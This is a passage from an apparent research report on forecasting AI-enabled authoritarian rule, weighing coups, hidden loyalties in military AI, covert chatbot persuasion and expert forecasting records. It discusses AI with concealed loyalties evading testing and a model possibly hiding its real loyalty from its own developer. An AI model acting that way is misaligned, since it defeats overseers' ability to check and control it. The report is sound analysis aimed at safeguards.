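The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject never came up for four in ten participants, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to encourage it. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Some participants also noticed the campaign, and they rated their chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it than users of an unmodified chatbot were.

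This is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing a democracy's politics by secretly adding an instruction to its chatbot. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could do more by training a model to persuade, and that even small effects can matter in a close election. They tested one policy that few Americans have strong views on, and expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

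Their result is less reassuring where a government already controls information. People who distrust a chatbot can't switch to another if the state permits only one. A government could also require people to have long political conversations with AI at school or at work, which would look more like the paid experiments than like ordinary use.

None of the three studies tests the step in Freedom in Security where persuasion software distorts the judgement of the leaders who use it. Officials who consult an AI about policy every day would have the long political conversations that ordinary users avoid, but they would also hear from colleagues, journalists and opponents who disagree. There is now evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but the idea that it could corrupt a whole government is still speculative.

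### Who could stop it?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that if AI helps someone seize power, other people can use AI to stop them. Davidson accepted this for cases where everyone has similar AI. It fails when one group has much better systems or when the state decides whom its own machines obey. For example, an opposition party with an excellent AI adviser still can't change the software in the army's drones. Competition between developers, and open-weight models that trail the best ones by only months, therefore help against exclusive access but do little about official systems loyal to one person.

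Time is a better defence against that danger, because an army has to design, buy and build the machines that replace its soldiers, and legislators can see at least some of this happening. Davidson told AXRP that a real military would use hundreds of different AI systems, not identical robot soldiers, and that bringing them all under one person's control might prove too hard. Armed forces already check their equipment for foreign sabotage and might also find other hidden loyalties. Even if every test missed a hidden loyalty, someone who kept a copy of the model could find it years later with better tools.

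A company that planned such a takeover would have its own reason to hesitate, because an AI that can hide its loyalty from outsiders might also be hiding its real loyalty from the company. Davidson thinks good internal testing could settle this doubt, but agrees that companies worried about misaligned AI would be more cautious. A president who openly demands loyal AI doesn't run the same risk of exposure, which makes openly loyal AI harder to guard against.

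Governments could use the time to set rules. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent providers and that no single person command enough machines to stage a coup. It is uncertain whether governments will do this, because leaders would have to adopt rules that limit their own power, and a war or arms race would give them a reason to deploy AI first and add safeguards later.

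Finally, developers can train AI to follow the law, so it might refuse orders that would help someone seize power. If that training worked reliably, it would restore the check that human soldiers provide. Davidson thinks that AI systems designed to preserve a balance of power could leave democracies safer from coups than they are now. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI has to follow one of them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits also suggests that some governments will resist restrictions on what their AI will do.

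These replies are more convincing for established democracies, which have independent courts, rival parties and competing suppliers, than for autocracies. Davidson thinks countries such as China and Russia are at the greatest risk because their leaders already hold most of the power they would need. The most likely early effect of a structural break may be that existing autocracies become harder to remove.

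### Combining a base rate with a possible break

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the historical record and the argument that AI will make it irrelevant. Each can serve as a model of the future, and the forecast is their average, weighted by how likely each model is to be right:

P(outcome) = P(no break) × P(outcome given no break) + P(break) × P(outcome given break).

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a particular established democracy falls under authoritarian rule within 30 years. The numbers here are invented. Based on the historical record, we estimate a 1% chance if rulers continue to need people. The chance rises to 15% if AI removes that need during the period, which we think is 20% likely. The forecast is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%.

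Of the 3.8%, 3 percentage points come from the model we consider less likely. A forecaster who simply picked the likelier model would say 1%, and one who found the argument about AI exciting might say 15%. Halving the base rate to 0.5% would lower the forecast only to 3.4%, so further work on the historical count would achieve little. The other two inputs matter much more:

| Invented chance of a break | Forecast if a break means a 5% risk | Forecast if a break means a 15% risk |
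|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

The risk given a break has to allow for rivals, courts and refusals by the AI systems themselves. Each obstacle should lower only the probability it affects. For example, slow deployment makes a break within 30 years less likely, while a rule against single-person command makes a coup less likely to succeed after a break. Lowering both probabilities because of the same obstacle may count it twice.

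A break could also make democracy safer. Suppose we split the 20% into a 15% chance that AI frees rulers from needing people and a 5% chance that it enforces constitutional limits so well that the risk falls to 0.2%. The forecast becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.05 × 0.2%, or about 3.1%.

New evidence should change the weights, but a quiet period in one country changes them very little. If a third of each model's risk falls in the first decade, ten years without a takeover would reduce the chance of a break only from 20% to about 19%, because a takeover in that decade was unlikely under both models. Direct evidence about the mechanism is more useful. Suppose a large state replaces most of its riot police with machines, and we judge this four times as likely if a break is coming as if it isn't. The chance of a break then rises from 20% to 50%, and the forecast rises from 3.8% to 8%.

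How much weight to give the historical record also depends on the question. A forecast of whether a government will renew a surveillance law in 2028 can rely almost entirely on past renewals, since parliaments have kept renewing such laws without any help from AI. Past rates of democratic reversal need more caution when used to forecast several decades ahead, because leaders who lost elections in the past would have needed armed people to keep them in office, and AI might end that dependence.

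## How accurate have long-range political forecasts been?

Few people have made political forecasts decades ahead and recorded them precisely enough to score. The main exception is a set of forecasts collected by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked specialists in 1988 and 1997 what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how accurate they were.

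### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also judged whether secession, war or negotiation would change borders in 40 cases. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear weapons because they had worked or published on the subject. Nine in the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

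Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The study also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

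| 25-year forecasts | Share that happened | No-change rule | True-frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both rules at 25 years, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts gave countries that later went nuclear an average chance of 72% and the rest 9%, compared with 52% and 13% from the non-experts. On borders, the experts gave the changes that happened a 37% chance, slightly lower than the non-experts' 41%.

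The nuclear result is encouraging, but it depends on only three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm. They did not ask forecasters whether a country would become a dictatorship.

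*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events have causes regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone can see them. A few facts help greatly in predicting whether a country will build a nuclear bomb, such as whether it has a weapons programme, feels threatened and could be deterred by sanctions. Borders, by contrast, change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on secession in Sri Lanka, Canada and Iraq at once.

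Authoritarian takeovers look more like border changes, since they can begin with a coup, an emergency law or a captured court. This suggests that specialists will have little advantage in predicting which government falls and when. But Treisman also found that the effect of economic development on democratisation is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. Forecasts of slowly changing background conditions may therefore be more accurate than forecasts of particular crises.

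The study also found that people adjust their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most participants who began at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this formula requires. The same calculation can extend a five-year rating of a political risk to 25 years, but only if the risk stays constant.

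Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to score. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better, but a war would have reversed the ranking. Even with a 5% risk every year, there would be a 28% chance of no nuclear war in 25 years, so the absence of a war doesn't show that the risk was low. Estimates of stable totalitarianism have the same problem. If no such regime appears, a forecaster who said 0.3% and one who said 5% will both get nearly perfect scores.

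### Who predicts dramatic change?

Tetlock's better-known study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), mostly covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Experts struggled to beat people from other fields, or a rule that projected past rates of leadership turnover, policy change and economic growth. Their accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the book did not find that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though critics often summarise it that way.

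The book distinguished "hedgehogs", experts who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on several. Hedgehogs were more willing to predict dramatic change, whether good or bad. They got some of these predictions right but also raised many false alarms. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that derive a political future from a single cause, including AI. Such forecasts are still worth considering, because failing to foresee a dictatorship does far more harm than a false alarm.

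### American democracy over months and years

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, provides a quicker test on a subject closer to authoritarian rule. Since 2017 it has asked experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. If the initial fall had continued at the same rate, the rating would have reached zero around November 2026.

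The experts also estimate the chances of specific events, such as an election dispute in which political violence kills more than ten people. These estimates can be checked against what later happened, unlike ratings, which describe the present. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked 69 such events, all bad for democracy, from surveys up to October 2024. The experts gave them an average chance of 45%, and 22% happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average estimate was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

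Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better). Giving every event a 22% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored about 0.17. The median expert forecast for each event also scored 0.17, so by this measure the median forecasts were no more accurate than the base rate.

However, they ranked the events well. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. When Little used this pattern to correct the medians for pessimism, the score improved to 0.10. The correction was fitted to the same events used to score it, so it will probably do less well on new ones.

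The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were barely better than chance. Specialists in American politics made the most accurate forecasts. This somewhat supports Little and Meng's suspicion that pessimistic experts have lowered democracy scores. It doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic over time, because the survey's questions keep changing.

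Little also corrected experts' forecasts for President Trump's second term, which allows a small test on new events. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by the end of June 2025. The correction cut this to 14%, and the parliamentarian stayed. Experts thought it very likely that the administration would suspend a prosecution related to the 2020 election or the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The correction barely changed this estimate, and Trump ordered the pending riot cases dropped on his first day in office. Both outcomes favour the corrected forecasts, but two events are far too few to validate the method.

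A larger test is under way in a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where anyone can estimate the chances of events that would damage American democracy. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025–2026 had happened, four of them before the tournament opened. The other seven were the five that forecasters considered most likely and two that they had put at only 13% and 7%. The 7% estimate was too low because most of the human forecasters had missed the news that a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress, which AI forecasting systems detected sooner.

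The count of 11 events is a minimum, because an event can be counted as having happened at any time but usually can't be ruled out until the year ends. A fair comparison with the forecasts won't be possible until January. Even then, it will provide little evidence of the political scientists' accuracy, because they were asked only six of the tournament's questions in July.

Their most relevant forecast is for 2032. On average, they give an 8% chance that the United States will then have leaders who can't be voted out and face no real checks, which is close to this report's definition of authoritarian rule. They give another 27% to unfair elections with weak checks. Their past pessimism is a reason to lower both figures, but we can't tell from their record by how much. Most of the events they have been scored on were months away, and only one of the events they thought unlikely happened.

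### Technical and political claims in AI scenarios

Three well-known AI scenarios contain dated claims about politics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenarios mostly don't give probabilities for individual events, so we can check whether a claim came true but can't calculate a Brier score for it.

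The technical claims have done well. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous and seven wrong. The share fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Still, Kokotajlo's essay came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people expected such rapid progress. It also described AI systems that work for longer and in organised groups before answering, and AI assistants that become common in 2026.

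*AI 2027* has also made a good start. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged its description of coding agents fairly accurate. Aschenbrenner's record is more mixed. He expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do?*, which graded him a few months before that deadline, calls revenue the clearest miss because the best figure then was $60 billion. A reader's scorecard counted his forecasts of capability, scaling and investment as on track, but marked his forecast that open models would fade as wrong.

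The political claims have a weaker record:

| Scenario | Political claim | Expected | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | AI propaganda and censorship grow dramatically | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can measure |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Liberals and conservatives use separate internets | 2026 | Wrong |
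| *Situational Awareness* | The American government runs a project to build advanced AI | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Right in substance, but it happened earlier |
| *AI 2027* | China starts merging its leading AI developers into a state-backed collective | Mid-2026 | Looks wrong so far |

Six claims are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and a different selection could look better or worse. The reasons for the errors are more useful. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he based his failed forecast of a divided internet on a trend he saw in 2021. Technology companies seemed to be on the political left and were using moderation rules to influence debate. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to respond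 by building their own systems. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, some companies moved towards Trump, and others became more neutral.

This extrapolation failed because the trend depended on the choices of a few owners, who then chose differently. Kokotajlo is less sure about propaganda. He says he was probably wrong, but that the effect could be larger than it looks because people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results.

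Some political claims may never be judged right or wrong. *What 2026 Looks Like* describes the Chinese Communist Party privately bringing forward its timetable for annexing Taiwan, a claim outsiders can't check. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has reviewed past long-range forecasts, lists non-public information as one reason even precise forecasts can be hard to judge.

The Chinese merger in *AI 2027* is easier to observe. In the scenario it happens gradually over about a year, so it could still happen late, but Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were releasing or previewing rival models in mid-2026. The government project Aschenbrenner predicted also remains possible. Washington has moved in that direction by gaining influence over who can use the strongest models, but private companies still own and develop them.

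### Does technical success carry over to politics?

Some forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects, at least for forecasts up to three years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some with expertise in a relevant field and others with strong forecasting records on varied questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

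Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is a more direct test, since the same person made both kinds of forecast at the same time. He did much better on technology than on the politics of the internet. Treisman's explanation fits this difference. Companies kept improving AI by spending more on computing power and training, which was regular enough to project, but technology executives' support for political parties followed no comparable pattern.

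The scenario writers' technical forecasts have also changed a good deal. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the project's forecasts much earlier. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

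The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, not about what governments will do with it. The forecast also doesn't predict whether governments or companies will deliberately slow AI down, which is one of the most important political questions, but treats it as a condition.

A political scenario can still become more likely if AI arrives earlier. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance of such AI by 2035 from 60% to 90% because of the November update, and thinks it would then have a 2% chance of leading to authoritarian rule in a particular democracy. The risk by that route rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. If the 2% should be 0.4% or 10%, the risk with the 90% estimate is 0.36% or 9%. The political estimate affects the risk far more in this example, and a good record of predicting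 AI progress does little to support that estimate.

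## When is a weaker scenario more useful than an extreme one?

A parliamentary committee using the surveillance story in Freedom in Security could study a mild version, in which the police keep their emergency powers for twenty years while elections go on as before. It could also study the extreme version that Martin scored, in which the surveillance becomes total and never ends. The extreme version is worse but less likely, so the committee needs some way to weigh probability against harm.

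### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next 30 years a democracy has a 50% chance of at least widening its surveillance, a 15% chance of reaching at least entrenched emergency rule, a 5% chance of reaching at least authoritarian government, and a 0.5% chance of permanent totalitarian rule. The chance that the country stops at a particular stage is the chance that it reaches that stage minus the chance that it goes further. We then multiply the result by that stage's harm, counting the harm of wider surveillance as 1.

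| Stage | Chance of getting at least this far | Chance of stopping here | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider surveillance | 50% | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| Entrenched emergency rule | 15% | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Authoritarian government | 5% | 4.5% | 40 | 1.8 |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5.0 |

Permanent totalitarian rule, the least likely outcome, accounts for 5 of the 8.15 units of expected harm, or 61%. But if its harm is 100 instead of 1,000, it contributes only 0.5, and authoritarian government contributes the most. The two contribute equally if permanent totalitarian rule has a harm of 360. Wider surveillance, the most likely outcome, contributes the least in both versions, so a committee that chose what to study by probability alone would choose the stage with the least expected harm.

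The ranking is just as sensitive to the last probability. With the harm back at 1,000, permanent totalitarian rule outweighs authoritarian government if its chance is above roughly 0.19%. Clare's two published estimates for stable totalitarianism, 0.003% and 0.3%, fall on either side of that threshold. They describe a different event, so they can't be used in this example, but revising an estimate that much could easily reverse the ranking.

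### The case for weak variants

By the entailment rule, a country is at least as likely to reach a weak stage as an extreme one that includes it. A more practical advantage is that people can check forecasts of the weak stage sooner. If 20 similar democracies independently faced the odds in the example, we would expect about ten to widen surveillance. If 18 did, the 50% estimate would almost certainly be too low. Among the same 20 countries, we would expect an average of 0.1 cases of permanent totalitarian rule, so seeing none would hardly help us choose between estimates of 0.5% and 0.05%. Even if a totalitarian regime did arise, nobody could tell in its first decade whether it would be permanent.

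Weaker scenarios also point to particular laws and offices that someone could change. A parliament worried about entrenched emergency rule can make the powers lapse unless two-thirds of members vote to renew them, or require the police to delete data after a year. It's much harder to think of a measure aimed specifically at a regime that has already won. In the 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism, Clare notes that most readers can't influence the forces that ended past totalitarian regimes. Clare's suggestions, including rules for advanced AI, technologies that protect individuals, and support for democratic institutions, mostly apply well before a regime has won.

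If extreme outcomes usually develop from milder ones, an early safeguard also reduces the later risks. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of reaching entrenched emergency rule, from 15% to 7.5%, and the odds of each later step stay the same. The chances of the two worse stages also halve, and total expected harm falls from 8.15 to about 4.3. A safeguard that halved only the chance of the last stage, from 0.5% to 0.25%, would reduce the total to 5.75.

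This advantage disappears if the extreme outcome usually arrives by another route. Suppose four-fifths of the 0.5% comes from sudden takeovers, such as a coup carried out with AI, which the early safeguard does nothing to prevent. The early safeguard then leaves total harm at about 6.3, and the late one becomes the better choice. The committee therefore needs some idea of how countries reach each outcome, as well as how likely and how bad it is. Evidence about emergency powers and evidence about AI-enabled coups lead to different priorities because they concern different routes.

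### The case for extremes

The main reason to study extreme scenarios is that some harms don't end. If each year of authoritarian or totalitarian rule does one unit of harm, a regime that lasts 40 years has a harm of 40 and one that lasts 1,000 years has a harm of 1,000. On this view, the last row of the table isn't an exaggeration, and a regime that lasted many thousands of years would deserve a far larger number.

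Societies usually improve their safeguards by suffering a failure and then fixing it, as Britain did when it ended internment. A permanent dictatorship would also prevent this, so a country that waited for evidence from one would be unable to act on it.

This argument has no natural stopping point. If we set the harm of permanent rule at 1,000,000, that scenario contributes 5,000 units and the other rows no longer matter. Even if it were a hundred times less likely, it would still contribute 50. A rater who reasons this way will always prioritize the worst scenario anyone can describe, however weak the evidence for it. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but in practice it means that one guessed number determines the result. It seems better to report the extreme outcome separately, with its own probability and harm, than to include it in a total.

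Extreme scenarios are also useful for stress tests, which check whether something would survive conditions that nobody expects. This use depends much less on how probable the scenario is. Bank regulators, for example, check whether banks could withstand a deep recession without forecasting one. A mild scenario can't test a surveillance law this way because it usually assumes that the government obeys the courts. A rule that police need a judge's warrant to search a database protects people as long as the police respect judges. If a leader ignores judges, people are protected only if the data were deleted or never collected. A similar worry about who would hold the power weakened support for Section 702 in 2026.

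In a stress test, the committee still has to make some judgement about probability, since protection costs money and may make the police less effective. But it only has to decide whether the hard case is likely enough to justify these drawbacks, not whether its probability is 0.5% or 0.05%.

### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

The argument that weak variants lead to extreme ones needs a mechanism, and Bales offers one in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, published in *AI & Society*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the combined damage could amount to an existential catastrophe. The harms are familiar, and include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, unemployment, and growing inequality.

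Most of the work is done by the second claim. Bales argues that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others, and describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and leave the state less able to act.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to fix it.
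- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

A weakened society might then fail to stop a few people, companies or countries from accumulating power. AI-controlled armies and surveillance could help them keep it.

In the worked example, this would raise the chance of moving from one stage to the next. A country that reaches entrenched emergency rule has a one in three chance of going on to authoritarian government. If disinformation and unemployment raised that to one in two, and the chance of the last step stayed the same, the chance of permanent totalitarian rule would rise from 0.5% to 0.75%, and total expected harm from 8.15 to 11.3. A rater who scored surveillance, disinformation and unemployment as three separate scenarios would miss this increase.

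Bales doesn't claim that any of this is likely. Bales compares the method to NASA's mission planning, in which engineers examine plausible failures without first proving that they will happen. This is sensible when nobody knows what the future will look like. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, but the scenario can end with one in control. Bales argues that the starting conditions would be worth studying even if they held only briefly.

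Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves out most of the ways AI could help. Harms can also offset one another. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident, for example, might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. The route to dictatorship also involves a tension, because unrest and exhaustion weaken the state, while a surveillance state has to be strong. Bales suggests that different countries could go different ways, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds a step that needs its own evidence.

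### Two profiles of a similar danger

80,000 Hours has profiled two versions of the danger and ranked them very differently. It labels stable totalitarianism, the subject of Clare's 2024 profile, "sometimes recommended" as a problem to work on. It gives extreme power concentration, which Hadshar profiled in 2025, the label "highest priority" and places it second in *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, behind AI systems that seek power for themselves.

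Clare's version requires a totalitarian regime to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Hadshar's requires a few people to end up making all the important decisions about the future. They don't have to impose an ideology or run a police state, and they might treat everyone else well.

Neither Hadshar's version nor Clare's is a special case of the other, although Hadshar's looks like a weaker variant. A dictatorship that permanently controlled one large country could count for Clare but wouldn't for Hadshar, who notes that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. A company whose executives ran the world without any ideology would count for Hadshar but not for Clare. We therefore can't conclude from logic alone that Hadshar's version is more likely.

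There is good evidence that the change of definition mattered. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation was replacing stable totalitarianism with a "differently framed" article on AI-enabled power grabs. It says the old entry "covered similar ground", but the organisation wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most likely to be severe and urgent. It was also worried that small groups could gain dangerous amounts of control without becoming totalitarian in the traditional sense. Clare had written that low probability was the only reason stable totalitarianism might not be among the world's most important problems. A definition that includes more likely outcomes could therefore raise the ranking without any new evidence about AI.

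But Hadshar does add arguments. Clare's calculation includes a step in which a leader or group tries to entrench its rule. Hadshar describes three routes to concentrated power, and only the first clearly requires such an attempt:

- **Power grabs.** People use AI to seize control of a government or another institution, for example through an automated military coup.
- **Economic forces.** About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A company that replaced much of that labour could become rich enough to influence or bypass governments. A government that got most of its revenue from such companies would also have less reason to serve its voters.
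- **Interference with knowledge.** People come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, or events move too fast to follow, so that they don't notice the loss of power in time to organise against it.

Hadshar uses a story about a fictional company, Apex AI, to show how these could combine. Apex automates AI research in 2029. The American government puts all AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape every major decision. Nobody in the story cancels an election, so someone who looked only for the signs of totalitarian rule could miss what was happening.

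Rankings also depend on what people can do. 80,000 Hours judges problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are, and Clare thought it was hard to make progress on stable totalitarianism. Hadshar lists more specific measures, such as checking AI models for hidden loyalties, giving legislatures and auditors access to the best systems, and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these apply long before anyone controls the world, which is the practical advantage of considering weaker variants. But Hadshar advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. For instance, stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official.

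We can't calculate how much of the higher ranking comes from the definition. Hadshar gives no overall probability, and 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it was unsure how likely or severe power grabs could be. The organisation had also just decided to focus on helping people prepare for advanced AI, which probably raised the ranking too. Asking the same people to rate both definitions, before and after reading the new arguments, could separate the effect of the definition from that of the arguments. If, to use invented figures, they rated the narrow version at 0.3% before and 0.6% after, and the broad version at 3% before and 6% after, the definition would account for a tenfold difference and the arguments for a doubling.

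Without such a test, the definition still seems to be a large part of the explanation. The case for permanence barely changed between the profiles, since both rely on AI to remove the same checks on a ruler. The biggest changes were in which futures counted and how they might come about. The higher ranking is therefore not a sign that permanent totalitarian rule itself has become much more likely.

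### The reasonable worst case

British officials plan for scenarios between the mild and the extreme. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They aim to prepare for something serious without spending money on every imaginable disaster.

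Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls for a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, so that officials can compare risks consistently. These versions are not forecasts. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, states that its worst cases do not predict what is most likely to happen.

Officials then place each scenario on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. They estimate likelihood over two years for malicious threats, which can change quickly, and over five years for everything else. The likelihood levels range from below 0.2% to above 25%. A new pandemic that infects up to half the population, for example, has a likelihood of 5% to 25% and the highest impact level.

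The method would work poorly for the later stages of the worked example. If the risks are constant over the 30 years, the 5% chance of authoritarian government becomes about 0.3% over two years, which falls in the second-lowest level. The 0.5% chance of permanent totalitarian rule becomes about 0.03%, which falls in the lowest level. It would get the same rating as something a thousand times less likely, and officials might well leave it out as an unlikely extreme. The grid is also a poor fit for a gradual slide because it is meant for sudden events. The government assesses long-term challenges, including the effects of AI, separately, although the 2026 register has a new entry on threats to democracy and potential interference.

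Risk assessments can mislead when they combine the probability of a broad class of events with the severity of its worst case. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, official assessments had ranked pandemic influenza as Britain's most significant emergency risk since 2005. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% includes the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 as well as the disaster of 1918, so multiplying it by 750,000 would overstate the expected deaths from a worst-case pandemic. Combining the likelihood of mild surveillance with the severity of totalitarian rule would overstate the expected harm from totalitarian rule in much the same way.

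The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main complaint was that planners relied too heavily on one scenario. NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service organisations, lists this among five flaws the inquiry found. Another was that planners had prepared to cope with a disease's effects rather than to stop its spread. The inquiry's *About this module* recommends replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

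Mark Sedwill, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told the Covid Inquiry that the government acted slowly in 2020 because it focused on how likely the worst case was and not enough on what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, later found that all four of the United Kingdom's governments knew that up to 80% of people could be infected in the worst case, yet failed to grasp the urgency. She called February 2020 a "lost month" (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). The two accounts are compatible because ministers had an extreme scenario but lacked intermediate ones to show them which path the country was on and when to act.

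The government agreed in January 2025 that planning should not depend on a single scenario. The 2026 guide still describes only one reasonable worst case for each risk, although it adds that a pandemic could infect more or fewer people than the scenario assumes. Democratic decline needs a range of scenarios even more than a pandemic does. If officials chose a military coup as their only worst case, they would plan to protect the parliament building and might ignore an emergency law that parliament renews every year.

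### When the extreme becomes the default

Climate researchers have long argued about what happens when people mistake an extreme scenario for the expected one. In 2011 they published four pathways for greenhouse gases, so that different teams could run their climate models on the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, described a high-emissions world without any climate policy, where extra heating reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The pathways came without probabilities, but many researchers and journalists began to call RCP8.5 "business as usual".

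Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in a 2020 article in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, although renewable energy had become cheap and many countries had adopted climate policies. That scenario leads to warming of nearly 5°C by 2100, while they expected about 3°C under the policies then in place.

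Treating an extreme scenario as the expected one also distorts estimates of what policy can achieve. Suppose a study compares RCP8.5 with a path that limits warming to 2°C and credits new climate policy with the whole difference, 3°C of avoided warming. If the world is on course for 3°C, new policy would avoid only 1°C, so the study overstates its effect threefold. A study of an AI surveillance law would exaggerate the benefits of rejecting the law in the same way if it compared rejection with a future of total and permanent surveillance.

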